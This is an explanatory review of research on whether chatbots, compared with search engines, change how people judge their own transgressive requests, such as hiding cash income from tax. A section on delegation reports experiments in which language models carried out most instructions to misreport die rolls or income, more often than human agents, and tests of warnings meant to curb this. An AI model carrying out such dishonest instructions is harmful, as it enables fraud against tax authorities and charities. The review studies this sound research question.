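# Does a conversational interface change how people judge the wrongness of their own requests?

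## What the question means and how perceived wrongness is measured

A conversational interface, such as ChatGPT, takes requests in ordinary sentences, answers in sentences that depend on what the person wrote, and allows further turns. A search interface, such as Google's, takes a query and returns a ranked list of links, which the user has to open and judge. People use both to make transgressive requests, which are requests whose fulfilment would break a moral rule or a law that the user knows of. The question is whether a conversational interface changes how wrong such a request seems to the person making it. This is partly a question about software, and partly an old question in moral psychology about how people who think of themselves as decent manage to do things they disapprove of.

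A self-employed carpenter earned $6,000 in cash last year and wants to leave it off her tax return. She could type "unreported cash income audit chance" into a search engine. She could write to a chatbot, "I made about $6,000 in cash from small jobs, how do I leave it off my return without causing problems?" Or she could ask a friend over dinner whether anyone would notice. In all three cases, she has the same aim and knows it is illegal.

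### Wrongness, shame, fear and commitment

If the carpenter feels more at ease with the chatbot than with the friend, her ease could have several causes, so it doesn't by itself show that the chatbot made tax evasion seem less wrong to her.

Perceived wrongness is her own judgement of how wrong the request is. She might think evasion quite wrong but asking about it harmless, so researchers have to specify which of the two a questionnaire means. Shame is a feeling about herself, usually when somebody is watching. She can feel it strongly at the dinner table but not at the keyboard, even if her judgement hasn't changed. Fear of exposure is about consequences, since the friend may talk, the search engine keeps a history, and the chat log records a confession in her own words. If she became certain that nobody would ever find out, she would stop being afraid but would still think the request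 wrong. Commitment is how firmly she intends to carry out the plan and how hard it would be to dissuade her. She could be fully committed to something she thinks seriously wrong, or never get round to something she thinks trivial.

Much of the research uses a broader idea, moral cost. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the cost of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as dishonest. A chatbot could therefore lower the carpenter's moral cost just by removing the onlooker, even if she still judged the request as harshly as before.

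### What a chat has that a search does not

Five features separate the two interfaces, and each could matter at a different point in the carpenter's evening.

- She writes full sentences. Keywords leave her some deniability, meaning room to claim (to herself or to others) that she did not ask for the wrong thing. "My return" leaves less. But a sentence can also state a goal, such as a smaller tax bill, and leave the method to the machine. This feature matters when she words the request.
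- The reply depends on what she wrote. A chatbot may answer, object, or ask what she means. If it raises no objection she may infer that the request is acceptable, an inference that goes by the name of implied permission.
- She gets one composed answer. A page of links might put the tax authority's notice on penalties beside a forum thread full of bad advice, and she would have to choose. This could affect which warnings she meets and how much of the deciding feels like her own.
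- She can go on. Further turns let her refine the request, argue with a warning, or ask for a schedule of steps, so they bear mostly on commitment. They also give more room to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant.
- The replies carry human-like cues, which could create social presence, the sense that there is someone on the other side of the exchange. That could bring back some of the shame she would feel with the friend.

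These features occur together. *Personality over Precision* (2025), a survey of 173 people about ChatGPT and Google, describes conversational search as interactive, personalised and engaging. An experiment that only compared a chatbot with a search engine would change all five features at once, so researchers could not tell which one caused any difference in people's judgments.

Chatbots also differ in how often they use human-like cues. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, sort these cues into linguistic ones (a warm style, the word "I"), behavioural ones (delivering a verdict when the user asks for one) and cognitive ones (words such as "think" or "perhaps"). They generated 690 simulated requests for a moral judgement on everyday quarrels and gave them to four language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the first person in about 84% of its replies,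 and GPT 4.1 Mini in about 12%. A result from one chatbot may therefore not apply to another, at least where it depends on social presence.

Human-like cues do not guarantee presence either. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises earlier experiments with mixed results. In some, people cheated more with machines than with humans, whether or not the machine had human features. In others, they cheated less beside a robot or digital avatar that signalled awareness of the situation. Apparent awareness may therefore affect cheating more than a friendly manner does.

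### How people stay honest in their own eyes

Two theories from moral psychology explain why any of this might alter behaviour.

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed the first, self-concept maintenance, in 2008. In their account, people want the gains of cheating but also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as far as they can do both. The theory predicts a lot of small cheating and little brazen cheating. It also predicts that people will cheat more when the act is easier to interpret kindly. For the carpenter, forgetting one cash job is easier to square with an honest self-image than inventing a false set of books.

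In the theory's best-known demonstration, students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not inflate their scores on a puzzle task, while students who had recalled ten books did. Nineteen laboratories later repeated the procedure with 4,674 participants and found no such difference. The more general observation, that people cheat less than they could get away with, has better support. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) paid Swiss students for coin tosses that the students made in private and reported themselves. Those who used an online form reported roughly 23% of their losing tosses as wins, although nobody could have proved they were lying. That average may combine a few people who lied often with many who were honest, so it is consistent with the theory but does not establish it.

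The second theory, moral disengagement, comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) starts from the premise that people hold moral standards and normally reproach themselves for breaking them. But people can keep their standards and still feel no self-reproach when they break them. Bandura traces this to how they describe the act, whom they hold responsible, what they believe about the consequences, and how they regard the victim. The carpenter could disengage in all four ways, by telling herself that she is "keeping her tax bill down", that the app told her how, that nobody will miss the money, and that the government would only waste it.

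Bandura's cases are mostly atrocities, along with laboratory work such as Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people followed an authority's orders to give shocks they believed were harmful. Applying the theory to tax returns and chatbots extends it beyond these cases. Mensch and Ochasi make that extension in *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence* by argument, without new data on users. They expect AI to encourage moral justification, shifted responsibility, disregard for consequences and dehumanisation. Their list of the most likely mechanisms omits euphemistic labelling, Bandura's term for giving a harmful act a harmless name. This seems odd, because the systems mainly produce text.

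The two kinds of excuse in the carpenter's case would show up differently in a study. If she comes to call evasion "optimisation", the act itself looks better to her, and her rating of its wrongness should fall. If she decides that the chatbot is to blame, she may feel less responsible for the act while still judging it just as wrong. A study that measured only wrongness would miss that change.

### The measures and their weaknesses

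Asking people how wrong their own act was is the only direct measure of perceived wrongness, but it has problems. People shade their answers towards what others would approve of, which is known as socially desirable responding. Asking the carpenter to rate the wrongness of her request tells her that wrongness is at issue, which may change her view on the spot. People are also bad at identifying what influenced them. SciTechDaily, a science news site, reported on a 2023 experiment in which participants read moral advice, some of it attributed to ChatGPT. Eighty percent said the advice had not affected their answers, but the answers they said they would have given without it still leaned towards the advice. The experiment used an early model, but the weakness is in self-report, so newer models don't remove it.

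Third-party ratings avoid some of this, since an outsider has no reputation to protect, but the outsider may also interpret the request differently. In one experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people wrote instructions telling a human or a machine how to report die rolls for money. The writers classed 25% of their own instructions as requests for some degree of cheating, while outside raters classed 40% that way. Most of the disagreement concerned requests for partial cheating. The raters may have recognised dishonesty that the writers did not admit, or they may have read dishonesty into clumsy phrasing. Outside ratings therefore cannot replace the asker's own judgement, and using them that way is riskiest when requests are vague.

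Economists prefer to observe what people do when they can earn money by lying. In the die-roll task, participants roll in private and earn more for higher reported numbers. In the coin-toss version, half of all tosses should win. If people report a share *m* of their losing tosses as wins, and nobody reports a win as a loss, the reported share of wins is *p* = 0.5 + 0.5*m*, which gives *m* = 2*p* − 1. A group that reports 62% wins has reported 24% of its losses as wins. The method works only for groups, because a person who reports eight wins out of ten may have been lucky. Performance on such tasks predicts behavior outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging on public transport and misconduct in school.

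A tax game is closer to the carpenter's situation. In Köbis and colleagues' version, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross. The experimenters know what each person earned, so they can measure each person's evasion. But participants may realize this and declare honestly for fear of exposure.

All these tasks record conduct, which can have many causes. If people cheat more through one interface, cheating may have seemed less wrong there, or they may have felt less ashamed or less likely to be caught. Careful design can help narrow the explanations. Maréchal and colleagues gave the experimenters the same personal details about every participant and made individual lies impossible to prove. They then checked whether risk-averse participants responded more strongly to a human listener, as they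 should if fear of being caught explained the results, and found no significant evidence that they did. This weakens the case for fear but doesn't separate shame from perceived wrongness. The researchers themselves favour concern for one's image in the eyes of others as the explanation.

Stated intentions are the easiest measure to collect and the usual way to measure commitment. Stating an intention has no consequences for the participant, and Köbis and colleagues warn that people may understate dishonest ones. People also exaggerate effects when they only imagine a situation. When Maréchal and colleagues described their study to 156 survey respondents, the respondents predicted that participants would claim 7.3 wins out of ten to an automated voice and 5.9 to a person. The actual figures were about 6.0 and 5.4. The respondents predicted the right direction, but their gap was more than double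 the actual one. They were forecasting other people's behaviour, but there is little reason to expect the carpenter to forecast her own any better. A firmer test of commitment would be whether she goes through with the plan or drops it when someone gives her a good reason to.

### An effect of the interface, or a difference between its users?

A company might find more requests for help with tax evasion in its chat logs than in its search logs. Chatting might have made people more willing to ask, or people who already meant to evade tax might have chosen the chatbot. Maréchal and colleagues show that the second explanation, self-selection, is plausible.

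Their first experiment randomly assigned people to report coin tosses to a person or a machine, so people's own choice of channel cannot explain why they cheated more with machines. In their second experiment, all 380 participants first reported ten tosses through an online form. They then tossed ten more times and chose whether to report the results by calling the experimenter or using the form again. The group split almost evenly, but each extra win claimed in the first round raised the chance of choosing the form by about four percentage points. Since the tosses were fair, high claims indicate dishonesty on average, so the less honest participants were more likely to choose the form, which let them avoid reporting to a person.

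We can't predict from this whether people would choose a chatbot or a search engine, neither of which has a person on the other end. A would-be evader might like the chatbot's tailored help or distrust its record of the conversation. Researchers can use usage logs to see where people make transgressive requests, but to learn whether the interface changes anyone's judgement, they have to assign people to an interface rather than let them choose.

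### The missing experiment

Repeated literature searches in 2026 found no published experiment that randomly assigns people to make the same transgressive request through a search or chat interface and measures how wrong they judge their own request to be. One may exist under an unexpected description, but several recent studies come close enough to show what is missing.

Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting*, assigned people to use ChatGPT or Google Search for eight days. This is the right comparison, but the participants were pursuing informal learning. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) does measure moral judgement. Its 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to shift their views and four with a control chatbot. Ratings moved in the intended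 direction, towards strictness or leniency, and had moved further at a two-week follow-up. Ratings did not change after the control conversations. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people followed advice on a moral dilemma about as readily without reasons as with them. But a participant judging a scenario has nothing to gain from a lenient verdict, unlike someone judging their own request, such as the carpenter with a tax bill.

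| Study | Assigns people to chat or search | Concerns the participant's own wrongdoing | Measures how wrong it seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal and colleagues | Yes | No, informal learning | No |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | No, two kinds of chatbot | No, written scenarios | Yes, for the scenarios |
| Maréchal and colleagues | No, a person or a machine | Yes, false coin-toss reports | No |
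| Köbis and colleagues | No, various ways of delegating | Yes, instructions to cheat | Only moral emotions |

The last entry in the table is the closest anyone has come to asking people how they felt about their own dishonest requests to a machine. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about moral emotions at the end of all four main studies, but found no clear interpretation of the answers.

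## Giving instructions to a machine: wording, deniability and shared responsibility

Suppose the carpenter stops asking about her tax return and has a chatbot fill it in. She could tell it to leave out the $6,000, or she could tell it to get her bill as low as it can and not look too closely at how. Either way she is delegating, which means having a person or a machine act on her behalf, and this could make cheating feel less wrong to her in two ways. The vague instruction gives her some deniability, because she never asked for a false return. And with either instruction the chatbot fills in the form, so she may feel that it shares the responsibility.

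Both ideas are older than chatbots, and economists and psychologists first tested them on people dealing with other people.

### Leaving things vague

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to split some money and another has to accept the split. In some versions, the decider could leave themselves or the other person uncertain about how the choice would turn out. Deciders were significantly less generous in those versions. Apparently, some people who act fairly when they know the consequences of their choice prefer not to find out what those consequences are.

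Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result for the version in which people could choose to stay ignorant. Their experiment was double-blind, which in this kind of research usually means that even the experimenters can't link a choice to a person. This makes it less likely that the deciders were only protecting their reputations, and they may have been protecting their opinion of themselves.

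Indirect speech can also give people deniability. A driver who asks a police officer whether they can "settle this here" has offered a bribe but can still deny it. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) note that earlier work supports the idea that people speak indirectly to be less accountable to others. They also connect indirect speech to self-image, in line with self-concept maintenance, as when people steal $10 in tokens more readily than $10 in cash.

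### Acting through someone else

In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) studied harm done through a go-between and measured something close to perceived wrongness. Participants read about a drug company that sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. In one version, the company raised the price to $9. In another, it sold the drug to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. People who read only one version rated how unethical the company had been on a ten-point scale. They gave the direct price rise 6.85 and the sale 5.05, although patients paid more after the sale. People who saw both versions side by side judged the sale worse.

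Paharia and colleagues tested whether a company's limited ability to foresee or control what a buyer will do could justify the lenient ratings. They ran the story again with 518 people, fixed the final price at $9 and varied what the company knew. The direct price rise scored 7.45 and the plain sale 5.85. When the company knew that the buyer would raise the price, the sale scored 6.35. When the smaller firm was only a contractor, paid to sell at $9 under its own name, the score was 6.62, still below that of the direct price rise. A separate group, which rated all four versions together, was lenient only towards the plain sale, where the company's knowledge was in doubt. People were also less lenient when the researchers first asked them to consider whether the company had sold the drug to avoid bad press.

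These are ratings of somebody else's conduct. In the one experiment about participants' own choices, 743 people rated how likely they would be to pay for underpaid cleaning work. On a scale from 0 to 10, they averaged 3.61 for a firm charging $6.50 an hour and 3.05 for hiring a worker directly at $7. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and the firm's lower price could explain some of it. The choices were also hypothetical. The evidence that a go-between makes people's own conduct look better to them is therefore much weaker than the evidence about judging others.

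There is better evidence that a go-between changes what people do. In a variant of Milgram's obedience experiment, participants were more willing to have a victim shocked when they could direct another person to do it. In 2012, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher also studied blame. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) summarises their work as showing that some people prefer to pass a moral decision to someone else, that delegation leads to more selfish behaviour, and that third parties punish the delegator less. The lighter punishment makes the motive for delegating harder to identify, because a person who delegates may feel less responsible or may simply expect to be punished less.

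### Rules, examples and a dial

In 13 experiments grouped into four main studies, Köbis and colleagues tested whether a machine go-between has similar effects. The first two studies varied how much of the cheating a person had to spell out. Every participant saw the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60, so cheating could add at most 25 cents.

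The 597 participants in the first study either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to report for them. The researchers assigned each person to one of four methods.

| Method | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the ten rolls oneself | Every report matches the roll | About 95% |
| Writing a rule for each face of the die | Every rule reports the true number | About 75% |
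| Choosing one of three data sets to train the program | Choosing the set with accurate reports | About 50% |
| Setting a seven-notch dial between accuracy and profit | Choosing the "maximize accuracy" end | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had expected the data sets and the dial to lower honesty, because both let a person bring about a false report without stating one. Someone who turns a dial towards profit hasn't told the machine to call a two a six. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall from 95% among people who reported rolls themselves to 75% among those who wrote rules. A rule that turns a two into a six is about as explicit as a lie can be. One possible reason for the drop is that people reporting in person have to lie roll by roll, with the true number in view, while people writing rules can decide in advance and leave the reporting to the program.

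The 15% honesty rate for the dial should be interpreted carefully. Only one of the seven notches counted as honest, and the other six counted as cheating to some degree, so a person who set the dial at random would land on the honest notch 14% of the time. This is very close to the observed share, but it doesn't show that people set the dial at random. The result held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial to refer only to profit, and when they compared average reported rolls instead of the three categories, though careless settings would raise the average too. Some of the other 85% may have wanted a bit of both accuracy and profit, or may not have thought about what the middle of the dial meant, although deniability may work by letting people avoid thinking about it.

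The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. Among those who delegated, honesty was much the same as in the first study, with more cheating when the method was vaguer. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when the method was vague, but about half delegated whichever method they had.

In a supplementary study, participants gave no instructions. They chose a human or machine agent after seeing a series of its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. Someone who switches to a chatbot because it is known for being accommodating does something similar, without having to write anything incriminating.

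In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, said the results suggest that people have a moral compass and that delegating to AI makes it easier to ignore. If so, people would feel less uncomfortable about cheating when they delegate, but would still judge it about as wrong. This reading is plausible, but it is based on participants' choices, and the exit questions on moral emotions can't confirm it because they yielded no clear pattern. In the first study, the exit questions also asked how dishonest participants had been, which is close to a measure of perceived wrongness.

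### Asking in plain sentences

The third study is more relevant to the carpenter because people instruct a chatbot in writing, not with a dial for honesty. Each of the 390 participants reported ten rolls in person and wrote instructions to both a human agent and a chatbot. They classed 25% of their own instructions as requests for some cheating, based on what they had wanted the agent to report for each roll. That is close to the share of people who wrote dishonest rules in the first two studies, and far below the rates for the data sets and the dial.

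People also did not reliably ask the machine for more cheating than they asked of the human. The estimate leaned towards more cheating through the machine, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Outside raters and a language model, who assessed the instructions without being told who they were for, found no difference either.

The fourth study repeated the exercise with the tax game, using 695 participants after excluding probable bots and people whose instructions made no sense. On average, participants intended the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent 85.0%. On $10 of earnings, the machine would declare 21 cents less, and the Red Cross would receive about 7 cents less in tax. The difference was statistically reliable, partly because each person wrote to both kinds of agent and so served as their own comparison. Yet raters again found the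 two sets of instructions equally honest. People may have wanted the machine to cheat slightly more without asking it to any more openly.

Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points could matter a great deal to a tax authority, but the 25% is more relevant to how a chat interface affects an individual. When people have to put a request into words, they still seem to feel much of its wrongness. Most participants asked for honest reports, even though they could have written the verbal equivalent of the dial, such as "get me as much as you can". The researchers had even shown them videos of sample instructions, some of which only hinted at cheating.

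Many people who typed their instructions may never have considered cheating, an explanation these experiments can't exclude. The dial and the data sets gave people dishonest options to pick from, whereas with a blank text box they had to think of cheating and then word it. To separate this explanation from any reluctance to write a dishonest request, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a blank box or a menu of ready-made sentences. The answer would matter for chatbots that suggest messages for the user to click.

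Each person also wrote only one message, and the agent acted on it without answering, objecting or offering an alternative. The 25% therefore describes how people word a first request, not how they would word a second message after a friendly reply.

People didn't seem especially attracted to delegating, either. After trying all three ways of reporting, 74% of the participants in both studies said they would prefer to do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had asked for cheating.

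### What the agents did

The sharpest contrast in these studies was that language models followed instructions to cheat far more often than people did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them for matching what the writer had wanted. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4, and later to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Nearly all agents, human and machine, followed honest instructions. When the writer wanted full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time and each of the other models 98%. Across the die-roll and tax tasks, human agents fully complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests, although refusing could cost them money.

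The wording of the instructions doesn't explain the gap. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions, giving machines the texts meant for humans and vice versa.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. If people delegate *N* tasks, a share *q* of their instructions ask for full cheating, and agents carry out a share *c* of those, the number of fully dishonest acts is

*W* = *N* × *q* × *c*.

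In the die-roll task, writers classed 110 of their 780 instructions (about 14%) as requests for full cheating. If we round this to 15 in 100, machines that comply 95% of the time will carry out about 14 of the 15, while human agents who comply 25% to 40% of the time will carry out 4 to 6. The writers' moral judgement affects only *q*, which is the same in both cases. Switching from human agents to machines can therefore double or triple the number of dishonest acts without anybody thinking cheating is less wrong. If machines also make delegation easy enough that people do more of it, *N* rises and so does *W*. A company that sees more fraud after introducing a chatbot can't conclude that its customers have become more relaxed about fraud.

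The gap between human and machine agents was smaller in the tax game. In about 10% of instructions, the writer asked the agent to declare no income. Machines did so 61% of the time and humans 26%, or roughly 6 and 3 cases of full evasion per 100 instructions overall. But human and machine agents were completely honest equally often, 35% of the time, when asked to declare nothing. Most of the remaining human agents cheated less than asked by declaring part of the income, which machines rarely did.

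These human agents were strangers recruited online. An accountant with a licence to lose might refuse more often, and a loyal employee less often. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are weak evidence of how assistants behave in late 2026. The finding that *q* and *c* can change separately still applies, and an experiment on perceived wrongness has to examine *q*.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to lower *c* with three warnings to the models. One was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, one described misreporting a roll as dishonest, and one read "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each warning either in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users don't see) or at the end of the user's message.

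In the die-roll task, GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly switched to honest reports under all six combinations of warning and placement. The other three mostly kept cheating unless the outright prohibition came at the end of the user's message. In the tax game, where the models complied less to begin with, the other warnings also worked fairly well at the end of the user's message for every model except Llama. A reminder in the system prompt that misreporting income is dishonest made no significant difference.

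The researchers found this discouraging, since a general warning in the system prompt would be far easier to deploy than a separate prohibition for each kind of task. A dishonest user is also unlikely to add the prohibition. Because the people in these studies had already written their instructions, the tests measured how models respond to a warning. They did not measure whether a person would reconsider after seeing the same sentence under their own request, which matters more for perceived wrongness.

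### Whether the machine takes some of the blame

Köbis and colleagues varied the instructions people had to give. Other researchers have studied more directly whether people feel less responsible when a machine is involved.

The economists Hüholt and Szech gave 5,639 participants a choice between two real donations, $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. All participants could decide for themselves, but some could instead hand the decision to an AI and others to another participant. In the first experiment, 17% of those offered the AI used it, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In a second experiment with German and American samples, the shares were 27.8% for the AI and 18.3% for a person. This is surprising because people tend to dislike machines making moral decisions when they judge as outside observers.

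The second experiment also varied whether the donation was real or hypothetical, on the reasoning that a real decision carries more responsibility, which people may want to escape. Delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% in the hypothetical case to 29.7% in the real one, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%.

People who delegated rated their own responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale, and a further 0.19 points lower when the delegate was an AI. But participants chose whether to delegate, so those who delegated may have felt little responsibility to begin with.

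The finding about beliefs is better supported because the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could only delegate to a person rated it at 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people think better of the AI when that belief is useful to them. The differences are small, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale.

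The reasons people gave in the first experiment fit this account. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would decide better and 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Only about 27 people delegated to a person, and of these, 4% said the person would decide better and 44% mentioned handing over responsibility. An AI seems to give people a respectable reason for not deciding, though some may have sincerely believed it would decide better.

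Both donations in these experiments helped children and neither made the participant richer, so nobody did anything wrong. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman put participants' own money at stake by giving them $10 to divide with a stranger. Participants could involve ChatGPT, which would carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so, although it made the experiment much longer, and they gave significantly less. A control condition used the same procedure with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to isolate the effect of the responsibility that people ascribe to an AI.

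People again chose for themselves whether to involve the AI, and Tontrup and Sprigman found that generally generous people were more likely to do so than selfish people. They argue that generous people have the most to gain because keeping the money would otherwise trouble them more. People who ascribed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it. This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can make people feel less bad about acting selfishly, though keeping most of $10 is unkind but breaks no rule.

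Not every study finds this. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had people make a joint decision in a modified dictator game, either with another person or with a machine. They found no difference in perceived responsibility or guilt, and only a small, insignificant difference in people's choices. The studies may disagree because sharing a decision differs from delegating it, or because people in 2018 ascribed less to a machine than people ascribe to ChatGPT. Responsibility can also weaken when people delegate nothing. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, used participants' choices to train an algorithm, and people chose more selfishly when their choices were only one of many sources of training data.

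A simple model helps to separate the possible causes. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, use one in which a person who falls short of a social norm gets

*u* = *x* − γ(*c*\* − *c*)².

Here *x* is the person's payoff, *c*\* is what the norm requires, *c* is what the person does, and γ is how much falling short troubles them. Suppose someone divides £10 and the norm is to give £5. With γ = 0.5 they do best by giving £4, because the £1 they gain outweighs a moral discomfort of 0.5. If something halves γ to 0.25, they do best by giving £3, even though they still think £5 is right. Deniability and shared responsibility would both work roughly like a lower γ, whereas a change in perceived wrongness would be a change in *c*\*.

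Niszczota and Antoniou tested whether delegating a choice to a machine changes the social norm for that choice. They asked 1,153 people in the UK how socially appropriate each possible split of £10 would be, and paid them extra for matching the most common answer. One group rated splits made by a person, and the other rated splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the choice. People judged the machine's offers to be less appropriate, although the most common response was the same. In a second experiment, people found it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human. The experiments offer some evidence that people apply stricter standards to those who act through a machine, and none that they apply looser ones.

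That result concerns what people think others would approve of. People may be easier on themselves. Hüholt and Szech review one experiment that suggests this, in which participants ascribed more responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions than for other people's. Surveys can't settle the question by showing that people who excuse their conduct more readily also use AI more unethically. The excuses might make misuse easier, people who misuse AI might then look for excuses, or some people might be less scrupulous about everything.

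### From handing over an act to asking a question

Most transgressive requests to a chatbot probably delegate less of the wrongdoing than an instruction to file a false report does. If the carpenter asks how auditors discover unreported cash, she still has to leave out the income and sign the return herself. She can hardly tell herself that the chatbot did it. She might say that it told her how, but that is a weaker excuse. So the drop in felt responsibility seen in delegation experiments probably carries over only in part to these requests.

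Deniability may carry over better. A question about audits is more ambiguous than an instruction to report every roll as a six, because the carpenter asking it could be worried about an honest mistake or just curious. So the reluctance that Köbis and colleagues saw in written instructions may be weaker for written questions, where people can ask for what they want to know without saying why.

None of these experiments included a search engine, but they suggest that a chat interface could affect this first step in either direction. Writing out the whole plan may feel more wrong to the carpenter than typing keywords would, while stating only a goal may feel less wrong.

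Some requests also fall between asking a question and delegating the whole act. If the carpenter asked for an invoice that describes a cash job as a gift, the chatbot would produce the false document and she would only have to send it. Assistants already do more than this, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives filling out people's tax forms as one example. The more of the work an assistant does, the more directly the delegation experiments apply. The carpenter could well think the question harmless, the invoice dubious and the false return plainly wrong, so a study that compares interfaces has to hold the request constant.

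## Whether users feel watched or judged by a chatbot

The carpenter would probably blush if she asked her friend about the $6,000. A chatbot can't see her blush, so she might ask it more freely. But a chatbot seems to understand what she wrote, and people may treat anything that replies that way as though it had an opinion of them. If so, she would be guarded with it, and more so the better the conversation became.

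Researchers tested both predictions years before ChatGPT, mostly with interview software that asked people about their health and habits.

### Believing that nobody is listening

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues pointed out that people can become guarded because someone is in the room or because they believe someone elsewhere is following their answers. The researchers kept the room empty and varied the belief. Participants had a spoken interview with an animated character on a screen, which asked how well they slept, nodded, and expressed sympathy at bad news. Half were told that software controlled the character, and half that a colleague in another room did. What they were told did not depend on who was actually in control, and a person ran some of the interviews in each group.

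People who believed they were talking to software were less afraid of being judged negatively than people who believed a person was running the interview (16.5 against 18.6 on the questionnaire's total score). They also scored lower on impression management, the habit of making oneself look better than one is (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person was actually running the interview made no difference to either score. One participant said afterwards that "a human being would be judgmental." Hatmaker reports in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* that, in the journal version of the work, observers also rated people who believed they were talking to software as more willing to disclose.

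The differences are modest, and the researchers excluded more than a third of their 239 recruits, partly because some gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the character. Those exclusions make random assignment a weaker safeguard against other differences between the groups. Still, the experiment supports the first prediction and isolates it fairly well, because the character and the empty room were the same for everyone.

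The study doesn't compare a chatbot with a search box, since everyone talked to the same character. The carpenter also doesn't expect a person to be typing ChatGPT's replies. But if she suspects that someone at the company might read her chat later, she is a little more like the participants who thought a colleague was listening.

### Replies that seem to understand

The best evidence for the second prediction comes from Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*. The study is now dated, because its chatbot followed a script that matched patterns in what people typed. The researchers asked 165 students at an American university about their drinking, in a face-to-face interview, an online survey or one of four chatbot conversations. The four chatbots either had an animated face or had none, and gave either relevant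 or generic replies.

The relevant chatbot tailored its replies to the student's answers only during the small talk at the start. If a student mentioned hiking, it said it had wanted to try hiking for a while and asked when the student had started. The generic chatbot asked what else the student enjoyed doing, whatever the student had answered. Both then asked about drinking in the same words.

| How students answered | Days drunk in the past month | Drinks in a typical week |
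|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face interview | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Online survey | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Chatbot with relevant replies | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Chatbot with generic replies | 4.2 | 5.9 |

Students admitted less drinking to the interviewer, a 34-year-old man in professional dress. The drinking they reported did not differ significantly between the survey and the four chatbots taken together. Among the chatbots, however, students reported significantly fewer drunken days to those that gave relevant replies. They also reported fewer weekly drinks to these chatbots, but that difference could have been chance. The animated face had no significant effect, perhaps because it played on a loop and never reacted.

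Schuetzler and colleagues explain the result by social presence. A relevant reply makes the chatbot seem to understand the user's answer, and users may feel that something that understands their answer could also judge them for it. On this account, as a chatbot gets better at conversation, it loses some of a machine's advantage in making people feel less judged.

The researchers didn't report whether students felt judged, so this explanation rests on the drinking figures alone, and those figures fit it only partly. An online survey has even less social presence than a generic chatbot, so it should have drawn the most admissions, yet its 2.5 days are almost the same as the relevant chatbot's 2.6. Only the generic chatbot's figure differed much. Students may have exaggerated to a program that plainly wasn't following them. Schuetzler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell exaggeration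 from honest answers, because nobody knew how much the students really drank. The topic was also only mildly sensitive. In a separate group, students rated their comfort with answering truthfully about drinking at 4.67 out of 6, against 5.16 for exercise and diet.

Familiarity may also matter. Gratch and colleagues mention earlier work by Vardoulakis in which patients' answers became more socially desirable over time with a virtual human and less so with a text-based system. If that holds for ChatGPT, which most people use by typing, any early guardedness could wear off.

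### What users of language models report

In recent interviews, users of modern chatbots say they don't feel judged, even though the chatbots give relevant replies nearly all the time. This suggests that relevance alone doesn't make people feel judged.

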